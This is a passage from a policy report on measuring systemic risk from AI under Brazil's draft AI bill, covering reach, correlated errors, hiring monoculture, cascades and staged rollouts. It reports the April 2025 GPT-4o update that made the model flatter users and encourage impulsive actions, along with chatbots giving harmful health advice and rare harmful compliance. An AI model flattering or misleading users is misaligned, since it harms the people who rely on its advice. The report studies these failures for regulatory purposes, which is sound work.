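Schwab and colleagues place Brazil and Chile ahead of several G7 countries in legislating. If Congress passes Bill 2338/2023, Brazil will define general-purpose AI in binding law and impose duties directly on developers, both of which are rare in the survey. It is debatable whether Article 30 would count as an evaluation duty, because it requires developers to document tests only as far as is appropriate and technically feasible.

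Brazil's position also favours defining systemic risk mainly by effect and spread. The companies that train the most advanced models are in other countries, chiefly the United States and China, so the ANPD would have difficulty checking how many operations a training run took. It could more easily find out how many Brazilians use a system, which hospitals and agencies depend on it, and what complaints they have made. Capability would still be useful as a secondary indicator because it can bring a new model under the law before anyone in Brazil has used it.

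The survey also reports an argument that a developer can sell one model everywhere but give full documentation only to EU customers, because writing documents costs little compared with training the model. This low cost is an advantage for Brazil, because a developer that has already prepared its risk documents for the AI Office could give much of the same material to the ANPD at little expense. However, the developer has little reason to do so unless Brazilian law requires it.

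## Measuring how many people one recommendation reaches

A doctor who misremembers a drug dose can harm the patients of one practice. Other doctors mostly make different mistakes, so a patient who asks two of them may notice that they disagree. If a widely used AI model gives the wrong dose, patients of every practice can get the same bad advice. Textbooks and official guidelines can also spread an error through a whole profession, but they are public, so any reader can find the mistake and point it out. A chatbot's mistake is harder to spot because the advice is given in millions of private conversations.

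*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan et al., 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. He replaced table salt with sodium bromide and ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. To find out whether this harm to one person pointed to a systemic risk, an investigator would have to learn how many other people ask similar questions and how often they get a similar answer. The number who ask about health is certainly large, since about a third of US adults reported in March 2026 that they used AI for health information or advice.

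A model's wording varies from one answer to the next. As DeVerna and colleagues point out, the quality of an answer also varies with the model and even with the phrasing of the question, so two people with the same problem may get different advice. They are still exposed to the same tendency to go wrong on a given kind of question, and a regulator can measure that tendency.

### A formula for reach

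Over a stated period, such as a year:

Reach = people exposed × times each person relies on the output × share of outputs with the fault

A recommendation reaches users who ask the relevant kind of question, usually a small share of all users. It can also affect people who never use the system, such as job applicants whose CVs an employer feeds into it.

Suppose two million Brazilians ask one chatbot about sickness benefit in a year, each relies on its answers three times, and 1% of the answers are wrong. That makes 60,000 wrong answers, but the number of people misled depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are random, about 59,400 people get at least one wrong answer. If the model always misstates the rule for one kind of worker, and those workers are 1% of the people asking, 20,000 people get three wrong answers each. Asking again doesn't protect them, because the model repeats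 the mistake. A regulator should therefore ask for both the number of faulty outputs and the number of people who received them.

By the same arithmetic, a human adviser with 1,000 clients and the same error rate would give 30 wrong answers a year.

The developer or deployer can count users and conversations from its own records, but an expert has to check a sample of answers to estimate what share have the fault. A faulty update from the developer can change that share overnight for every user.

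### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are calculated from those percentages and the user base of more than 800 million a week that Çelebi (2025) reported the next day in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*.

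| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The user base has since grown by half. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. At the 2025 percentages, that would be 1.8 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. These are rough estimates, because both the models and their users have changed since 2025.

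Adding the rows would count some people twice, because one person can show several signs. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would overcount even more, because many of the same people return each week. The percentages are also hard to estimate because the conversations are so rare, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. For example, if 700 of a million users are in crisis, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake.

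Most importantly, the figures count people in distress, whatever the cause, so they do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been in distress without it, and it may have helped some of them. For the formula, OpenAI published the number of people exposed but not the share of bad responses in ordinary use.

OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these test cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, so the remaining 9% can't be applied to 1.2 million people to estimate how many crises ChatGPT mishandles each week. Clinicians who graded responses also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so any failure rate depends partly on who does the grading.

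For ordinary use, OpenAI gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% fall in responses on suicide and self-harm that did not fully meet its standards. A regulator would need the absolute rate, because at 1% the model would respond inadequately to about 12,000 of the 1.2 million people each week, and at 0.1% to about 1,200. The fall also shows a benefit of reach, since one update improved responses for everyone at once, which no training course could do for a country's doctors.

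### Why correlation matters as well as the total

Two systems can harm the same number of people on average and still pose very different risks. Suppose *n* people rely on a system and each has a probability *p* of suffering a harmful error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's outcomes, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both people always suffer the error together. The expected number of people harmed is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is

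np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula adds the variance for each person to the covariance for each ordered pair of people. Each of the *n* people contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which gives *np*(1 − *p*) in total. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance of *rp*(1 − *p*). The standard deviation is the square root of the total variance. The table uses 10,000 people and a 1% error rate, so the average is always 100 people harmed.

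| Correlation *r* | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 10 people |
| 0.001 | 1,089 | 33 people |
| 0.01 | 9,998 | 100 people |
| 0.1 | 99,089 | 315 people |
| 1 | 990,000 | 995 people |

If errors are independent, between about 80 and 120 people are harmed in 95 periods out of 100. If everyone shares the same error, nobody is harmed in 99 periods out of 100, and all 10,000 people are harmed in the other one. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice when comparing individual users, makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it is with independent errors, because the correlation applies to each of the almost 50 million pairs that 10,000 people form.

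A social security agency can probably correct 100 mistaken claims a year with its normal staff. If 10,000 arrive in the same week, people may wait months for money they need for food. A regulator who looks only at the average would rate the two situations the same.

How strongly errors correlate across conversations depends on the kind of fault. Random mistakes in 1% of conversations are nearly independent, whereas a model that has learned a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer to almost everyone who needs that rule. Testers can distinguish the two by asking each question many times in different words and checking whether the errors cluster on particular questions.

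### When every institution rejects the same person

The formula also applies when *n* is the number of decisions about one person. If ten employers judge an applicant independently, a mistake by one leaves nine other chances, but the applicant may have only one chance if they all use the same model. Researchers call this reliance on one model *algorithmic monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. They call its result, the same people succeeding or failing everywhere, *outcome homogenization*.

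Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies. The remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike as models improve.

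The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms decided at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so the 20% may not all be error. The rate was much higher when every firm used the same model, so using different models protects applicants somewhat.

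In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated when in their development models become alike. They tested two versions of ten openly available models from ten companies: the base model, trained only to predict text, and the post-trained model, trained further to follow instructions. Each version chose between two invented candidates in 760 pairings across 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, and repeated every choice 20 times. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival in most trials. If each model's preference were an independent coin toss, this would happen about 1% of the time.

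The exclusion rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. Most of the increase seems to come from models judging qualifications better and more uniformly, which employers would welcome. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates after post-training. Among post-trained models, the rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The experiment used short synthetic profiles based on US data and models small enough to run on one chip, so it shows that a shared age bias can arise but not how common it is in actual hiring.

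The best evidence from actual hiring concerns a technology older than generative AI. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. The records cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Among people who applied for four positions, pymetrics' algorithms recommended rejecting 10% from all four. The figure would have been about 3% if the decisions had been independent and every position had the average rejection rate of 42%. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, compared with 0.02% by the same rough calculation.

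For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. The share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets cover different kinds of jobs and countries, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that reliance on one vendor adds to the correlation. Part of the cause is shared data rather than shared software. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against a person in every application during that time.

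Applying more widely reduced the chance of being rejected everywhere. The researchers simulated the results that 939 applicants would have received from 495 of the company's models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who stayed within a realistic range of jobs needed 25 applications to bring their chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

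### Whether monoculture leaves more people without a job

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that these worries are exaggerated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though monoculture may change which ten. The applicant ranked second by the first firm can get the next job because the top candidate has already taken the first. They add that a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and remove. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applicants who got jobs got ones they preferred more when all firms used one model, because they had several offers to choose from.

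The argument is convincing for hiring if the number of jobs is fixed, but it is much weaker for the social rights in Brazil's definition. Everyone who meets the conditions for sickness benefit is entitled to it, so wrongly refusing one person does not free a place for someone else. If every office uses the same faulty model, applying at another office will not correct the error. The same is true of a wrong medical diagnosis or wrong advice about a legal deadline.

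Even in hiring, the distribution of harm matters as well as the total. If ten people are out of work in each of five years, they could be fifty different people who each lose one year, or the same ten people who lose all five. Long unemployment can ruin someone's health and finances, so the second outcome is much worse for the right to work.

### How existing laws measure scale

| Measure | What it counts | Number | What it leaves out |
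|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | 45 million | People affected by someone else's use; the error rate |
| AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | 10,000 | How many people each business serves |
| Brazil's 2023 bill, Article 18 | People affected, area, duration and frequency | None | The error rate; any threshold |

The Digital Services Act's threshold is about a tenth of the EU's population. The same share of Brazil's population would be roughly 21 million people. Online search engines must publish their average number of monthly users at least every six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, so the regulator does not have to rely on a single estimate made before release.

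ChatGPT shows how quickly such a number can become out of date. Its search function had 11.2 million monthly users in the EU at the end of October 2024 and averaged 41.3 million over the six months to March 2025, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* gives an average of 120.4 million by October 2025. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026. Article 29 of the Brazilian bill does not require the count to be repeated.

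The EU acted slowly despite regular user counts. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and mitigating systemic risks, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That deadline is fifteen months after OpenAI reported more than twice the threshold number of users. In the meantime, it was unclear whether a chatbot counted as a search engine.

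The classification still causes difficulty because many people chat with the model without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people OpenAI had declared by then were only those who used search, a fraction of ChatGPT's users in the EU. The two lawyers see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess, but the Commission has not settled the point. A Brazilian drafter could avoid this problem by counting everyone who uses any of the system's functions.

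Under Annex XIII of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market because of its reach if its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU. The Commission can use this in deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. Counting businesses captures indirect exposure that a count of users misses, because businesses pass a model's faults on to their customers, most of whom do not know which model they are dealing with. But a hospital network and a shop with one employee each count as one business. A model used only by nine state health systems would have nine business users and perhaps fifty million patients.

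Brazil's 2023 wording is the closest of the three to the reach formula. "People affected" includes patients and job applicants as well as users, duration sets the period, and frequency corresponds to how often people rely on the output. Area is also useful because a fault confined to one state may overwhelm its courts or clinics even if the national total is small. The drafter would have to add the error rate and a number.

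### Popular harmless tools and small groups

If the law defined systemic risk by user count alone, every popular tool would qualify. A spelling corrector with 100 million users, for example, has more users than most medical systems ever will. The Digital Services Act partly avoids this problem by using the count only to decide who must carry out a risk assessment. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Roblox, a games platform with 46.6 million declared users, came under the same duties as ChatGPT. Roblox therefore has to examine its risks, and it could find that some are small.

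The reach formula answers the objection more directly, provided the regulator counts only faults that affect a fundamental right. A writing assistant that suggests clumsy sentences to 50 million people then has a reach of zero. But the same assistant may look harmless only because a more serious fault is rare. If it reveals one user's private text to another once in every million uses, and each person uses it 100 times a year, it causes 5,000 breaches of privacy a year.

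The opposite objection, that a small group can lose a right entirely without coming near any national threshold, is harder to answer. If the social security agency used a model to read claims in an Indigenous language with 20,000 speakers, and the model misunderstood nearly all of them, the whole community could lose access to benefits. Yet the community is less than 0.05% of the EU's threshold of 45 million. Such a failure is plausible, since DeVerna and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots answer health questions substantially less accurately in languages other than English.

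This kind of harm may not show up in averages, even in a very large dataset. Across all the pymetrics applications, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 0.90, which passes the test US regulators use to flag possible discrimination (a ratio of at least 0.8). But when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants. Almost a third of Black applicants had applied for at least one of these positions.

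A regulator therefore needs to calculate reach both as a total and as a share of each affected group. Hacker and colleagues apply a similar test to discrimination. The groups have to be fixed in advance, because anyone who defines a group after the event can make it so narrow that the share is 100%, for example "people to whom the system gave this wrong answer". Suitable groups would be those the law already protects, such as people with disabilities or speakers of an Indigenous language, and people who depend on one public service and have no alternative provider.

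## Tracing how a local fault spreads

Suppose 300 public clinics use one AI model to sort patients by urgency, and an update makes it underrate chest pain in women. All 300 run the same version, so they start making the same mistake on the same day. Some of the women they send home later arrive at emergency departments by ambulance. Those departments fill up, and people with unrelated illnesses wait longer in hospitals that have never used the model.

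The clinics suffered a *common-cause failure*, in which many units fail together because they share a defect, supplier or update. The hospitals suffered a *cascade*, in which one failure sets off the next. The two need different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because both end with many things going wrong at once. Spare hospital beds would have limited the cascade but would not have corrected any triage decisions. Trying the update in ten clinics first could have kept the mistake out of the other 290. The distinction also affects the count of people harmed, because the reach formula includes the misjudged women but not the patients stuck in the hospital queue.

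### Three steps for an investigator

1. List what the copies of the system share.
2. List who depends on their output, directly or through someone else.
3. At each link, ask what would stop the fault and how soon.

The table gives examples for the first step. System instructions are text that a developer or deployer adds to every conversation to steer the model, and a safety filter is separate software that blocks dangerous questions or answers.

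| Shared component | Example of a fault | What fails together |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's learned parameters) | A wrong rule about a drug | Every product built on that version |
| System instructions | An order to be brief, which removes warnings | Every conversation in one product |
| Updates | A change that makes answers worse | Every copy that installs it automatically |
| Cloud provider | A data-centre outage | Every product hosted there, including those of rival developers |
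| Safety filter | Failure to recognise regional slang for suicide | Every product behind the filter, whatever its model |

A developer can usually complete this table from its own records. Deployers know more about who depends on the output, but Article 30 of the Brazilian bill places no duties on them, so a regulator would need another way to obtain the second list. That list should continue past the first user. In the triage example, it would run from the clinics to the ambulance service and emergency departments.

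For the third step, a nurse who reviews each triage decision might stop the fault if she has the time and information to disagree with the model. A second AI model that checks the first is less likely to catch the fault if both use the same weights or filter. The investigator should therefore check each safeguard against the list of shared components.

### How much protection a second check gives

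Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate what shared components do to a safeguard. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause and hit every unit in the group at once. In *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its own analysts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) divides a component's total failure probability, *Q*, into an independent part and a shared part:

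Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

If an error gets through only when two checks both fail, its probability is approximately

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose each of two checks misses 1% of errors. If they fail independently, both miss the same error 0.01% of the time. If a tenth of each check's failures are shared with the other, the figure is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%, which is about eleven times as high. The next table shows how many errors out of a million would get through.

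| Number of checks | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 198 | 1,081 |
| 3 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

When β is 10%, adding a third check catches only 80 more errors, because all three checks fail in the same 1,000 cases. Making the two existing checks less alike, so that β falls to 1%, instead catches almost 900 more. A regulator therefore learns little from a developer's list of five layers of protection unless the developer also explains how the layers differ.

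Two AI checks built on one model share its weights and training, so their β could be well above 10%. Testers can estimate the overlap by giving both checks the same cases. Of 100 errors that the first check misses, the second should also miss about one if the checks are independent and about 11 if β is 10%.

Buying from two suppliers does not guarantee a low β. NRC notes that different manufacturers can use the same design, and describes a 1998 failure at Sequoyah, a nuclear plant in Tennessee, where the packing that seals the feedwater pumps failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. A hospital would be in a similar position if it bought models from two companies and ran both behind the same safety filter.

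The beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure disables all units. Nuclear operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed models for that reason, though the NRC still considers it useful where data are scarce, as they are for AI. One of the replacements, the alpha-factor model, uses the shares of past events that affected exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. If 100 incidents among three hospitals' systems included 90 that affected one hospital, six that affected two and four that affected all three, the factors would be 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. A regulator can calculate these factors only if incident reports record how many deployers the same fault affected.

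### How far a cascade goes

The most useful number for cascades is *R*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) describes the branching-process model that engineers apply to power cuts. Each failed line independently causes a random number of further failures, each of those does the same, and the process ends when a generation of failures causes no more.

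One initial failure causes *R* failures on average in the next generation, *R*² in the one after that, and so on. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The average total is 2 failures when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 20 when it is 0.95. When *R* is close to 1, a small change in it matters more than a large change in the number of initial faults. If *R* is 0.9, preventing half of the initial faults halves the damage, while halving *R* to 0.45 reduces the average total from 10 failures to 1.8.

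A regulator could estimate *R* from incident records by dividing the number of follow-on failures by the total number of failures. For example, if 40 initial failures led to 20 more, *R* would be 20/60, or one third.

The hard part is deciding which failures to count. Suppose each failed clinic or pharmacy system causes, on average, 0.4 more failures among clinics and 0.4 among pharmacies. A health official who counts only clinics will calculate an *R* of 0.4 and expect 1.7 failures in total. Counting both gives an *R* of 0.8 and a total of 5. Qi and colleagues found the same kind of error in a simulated power grid, where their estimate was closer to the critical value of 1 when they included the effects of different types of outage on one another.

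The formula also gives only an average, and cascading that raises the average modestly can still make large failures much more common. *Exploring cascading outages and weather via processing historic data* (2017) reports an *R* of 0.28 for real power lines, which adds only about 40% to the average number of outages. Yet cascading made events with more than five outages about ten times as likely.

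Treating *R* as constant is a further simplification. In the utility records analysed in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data* (2018), a cascade became more likely to continue with each generation it passed through. Hospitals could well behave the same way, since the first to fill up can send patients elsewhere but the fifth may have nowhere to send them. An *R* estimated from small incidents would then be too low for large ones.

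The formula stops working when *R* is 1 or more. According to *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020), simple cascades have no typical size when *R* is near 1, and above 1 they divide into small ones and ones that spread through much of the system. An average across both groups would describe neither. For a legal test, asking whether *R* could approach 1 under bad conditions is safer than relying on a precise expected total.

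### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to an earlier OpenAI post archived by Longterm Wiki.

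The fault came from training, in which developers have a model write answers, score them with several reward signals and make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also made changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

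Several checks came before the release:

- Automated tests of capability and behaviour generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style.
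- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The beta factor helps explain why the user trial was a weak check. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. If people reward flattery, that feedback both trains the model to flatter and makes the result look like an improvement. The testers' impressions came from a different source, which was a good reason to give them more weight.

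OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly removed much of the effect. It began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

This was a common-cause failure, since the same weights generated everyone's answers and one user's flattering conversation did not cause another's. It may have led to cascades in people's lives, for example if someone left a job or stopped a treatment because the model encouraged it. OpenAI did not estimate how many people acted on such answers, and restoring the old model could not reverse any decisions they had made.

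### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Better figures are available for a failure in ordinary software. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that large organisations install, and frequently sends it small files that describe new kinds of attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it released a faulty file that crashed the Windows computers that loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

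The file's definition required 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024). This defect did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file specified a value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, went beyond the end of the data in memory and crashed the computer.

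CrowdStrike's checks shared a weakness, although they may have looked like separate safeguards. The tests missed the mismatch because they too accepted any value for the 21st input. The automatic validator that approved each new file also relied on the wrong number, 21. Four earlier files of the same type had worked in customers' systems, which made the company more confident, but they hadn't tested the faulty part.

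The company already released new versions of the program itself in stages. Its own staff received them first, then early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The small files did not go through these stages.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The consequences were broad because many belonged to organisations that run critical services. A regulator who looked only at Falcon's share of Windows computers would have dismissed the risk.

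In hospitals, the damage spread beyond the computers that crashed. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. The team had already been scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware attacks, so it had records from before, during and after the outage. Of the 1,098 affected services, 239 dealt directly with patients, including services for viewing medical scans and monitoring fetuses. About 58% of services recovered within six hours, but about 8% took more than 48.

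The scans could detect only whether a service responded from outside. Some hospitals may have kept working through backup systems, and the study did not measure injuries. Still, its method gives regulators a practical way to trace dependence on a supplier without waiting for each hospital to file a report.

Both mechanisms were at work. The computers failed from a common cause, since each crashed because it received the same file, not because another computer had crashed. The failures then spread to airlines, laboratories and hospitals that needed those computers. The beta factor assumes that a common cause makes every component fail, but machines that were offline during the 78 minutes did not crash.

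### Errors that pass between AI agents

AI agents can make cascades faster by acting on one another's output without a person in between. For example, a social security agency might use one agent to read medical reports, another to decide who qualifies for sickness benefit and a third to write the letters. If the first misreads a diagnosis, the second can apply the rules correctly and still refuse the claim, and the third will then explain the refusal in clear, confident language.

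*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes cascades that begin when one agent makes an unexpected error. The next agent typically accepts it without the sanity check a human colleague might make. The initial error is hard to foresee because an agent can do excellent work on one task and poor work on a closely related one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the analysis to agents that belong to different organisations. It identifies the use of a shared model as a risk factor, since agents with the same model have the same blind spots and are less likely to correct one another. A common cause can therefore worsen a cascade, because the shared defect makes each agent more likely to pass the error on.

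The number of agents that receive an output also matters. If an agent sends a false statement to five others, and each accepts it 30% of the time and passes it on to five more, *R* is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 and the error can spread through the whole network. Checks that reduce acceptance to 10% bring *R* down to 0.5.

Errors do not always grow as agents pass them on. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) follows false claims through chains of two to seven agents, and in some cases later agents weaken or correct them. Some chains fail because an agent overcorrects. A longer chain therefore offers more chances both to catch an error and to add one, so a regulator should not assume that the number of agents determines the risk.

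It may be possible to predict which systems are vulnerable by testing their parts. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how individual agents amplify, weaken or correct the errors they receive, then used those measurements to predict errors in the final answer. They tested six arrangements of agents in ten settings, using three models from the Qwen family. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the observed results (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical prediction. This method could help a deployer decide where to put a human reviewer. However, the result may not carry over to a chain that runs through several companies, because the tests used only one model family and covered only knowledge and reasoning questions.

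*From Spark to Fire* (2026) proposes slowing the spread of errors with a layer of software that checks the messages between agents and doesn't require retraining the models. The paper counts an error as spreading only when another agent clearly adopts it, so its measurements may miss an agent that accepts part of a wrong premise or relaxes a requirement without saying so. The checks also take time, and a deployer that needs instant answers may be tempted to turn them off.

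### Shared suppliers in finance

Financial supervisors have long distinguished common causes from cascades, under different names. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report by its scientific committee, lists five sources of systemic risk. Two of them match this distinction. *Common exposure* means that many institutions face the same risk factor, and *interconnectedness* means that losses can pass from one to another. The other three are heavy borrowing, a lack of substitutes for a critical service, and a mismatch between money that customers can withdraw at any time and assets that a bank cannot sell quickly.

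The report considers how 11 existing features of AI affect each of the five sources. The difficulty of monitoring AI contributes to all five, while the small number of providers and the uniformity of models each contribute to four. These counts reflect the committee's judgement of which connections exist, not how strong they are.

Its most useful observation for a regulator is that traditional bank stress tests can miss failures caused by a shared AI model. Supervisors use these tests to calculate whether banks would survive a crisis, tracing defaults from bank to bank through tables of what banks owe one another. But if many banks rely on the same AI model, a flaw or a corrupt data update can make them fail simultaneously even if they owe one another nothing. A map of contracts between hospitals or public agencies would also miss such failures unless it included their AI suppliers.

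Cecchetti and colleagues also describe how the discovery of a fault can itself spread harm. People may trust an algorithm too much while it performs well and abandon it quickly after seeing it fail. If many investors have relied on one model, the discovery of a flaw can make them all sell at once. Similarly, in public services, if one hospital announced a serious defect in the triage model, the other users might switch it off the same afternoon, with too few nurses on duty to replace it. Publishing the defect would still be right, but the authority should plan what clinics do next.

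There is little evidence so far of AI-driven financial crises. The report acknowledges that flash crashes, sudden price falls that fast automated trading can cause, have had limited effects and that prices soon recovered. It proposes adapting existing tools, including capital requirements and circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. A public agency could similarly suspend automatic benefit refusals when their number suddenly rises. Applicants would wait longer for a decision, but a faulty model could not refuse thousands of them overnight.

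### When one fix can reach every copy

Central control is also the best argument for shared systems, because a developer can correct every copy at once. OpenAI's change to the system instructions, for example, improved ChatGPT's behaviour for hundreds of millions of people within hours.

This advantage depends partly on whether the fix can reach the affected systems. OpenAI could restore the old model because ChatGPT was running normally apart from its answers. CrowdStrike withdrew its file much faster, but the computers that had crashed could not receive the correction over the internet. According to Tully and colleagues, repair required direct manual access to each machine. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them, so a hospital running its own copy keeps any fault until its staff replace the model, though it also avoids any bad update it has not installed.

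The channel that delivers a fix can also deliver a new fault, so the release process matters. In a staged release, a small group receives the update first, and the developer extends it to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike adopted this method for its small files after the outage and gave customers more control over when they receive them. OpenAI said it would sometimes add a test phase for volunteers and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

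Each stage of a rollout has to last longer than it takes to notice a fault. Suppose a developer with 50 million users releases an update to 1% of them, then to 10%, then to everyone, and a fault takes three days to notice. If each stage lasts two days, 5 million people have the faulty version when the developer notices, but if each lasts one day, all 50 million do. The GPT-4o release took two days and the fault became clear only on the fourth day, so the rollout had finished before OpenAI knew about the problem. CrowdStrike's fault crashed computers at once, so a first stage of two hours would probably have been enough.

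Releasing an urgent security update in stages leaves computers exposed while they wait for it. CrowdStrike sends its files quickly because attackers may already be using the methods the files describe. A rule could allow shorter stages for urgent security fixes, provided the developer records its reasons. It should not allow a developer to skip the first stage, since even a brief one can catch the faults that do immediate damage.

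A regulator can test a developer's claims about rollback by asking it to rehearse one and report how long it took to restore the previous version everywhere. Deployers need to rehearse too, because they have to manage until the fix arrives. Hospitals that lose their computers fall back on manual procedures, but Tully and colleagues cite research showing that staff are often poorly prepared for these procedures and that medical errors become more likely.

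## Estimating rare harms that testing before release misses

A staged release catches faults that the first users run into. It can miss a fault that appears once in a million conversations, because those users may not have enough conversations to trigger it. Tests before release are usually even smaller. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues note that a typical test set has hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day.

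*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example of how testing before release can miss rare harms. If one prompt in a hundred million leads a model to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably miss the problem, but ten billion prompts in ordinary use will lead to about a hundred such failures.

### What a clean test shows

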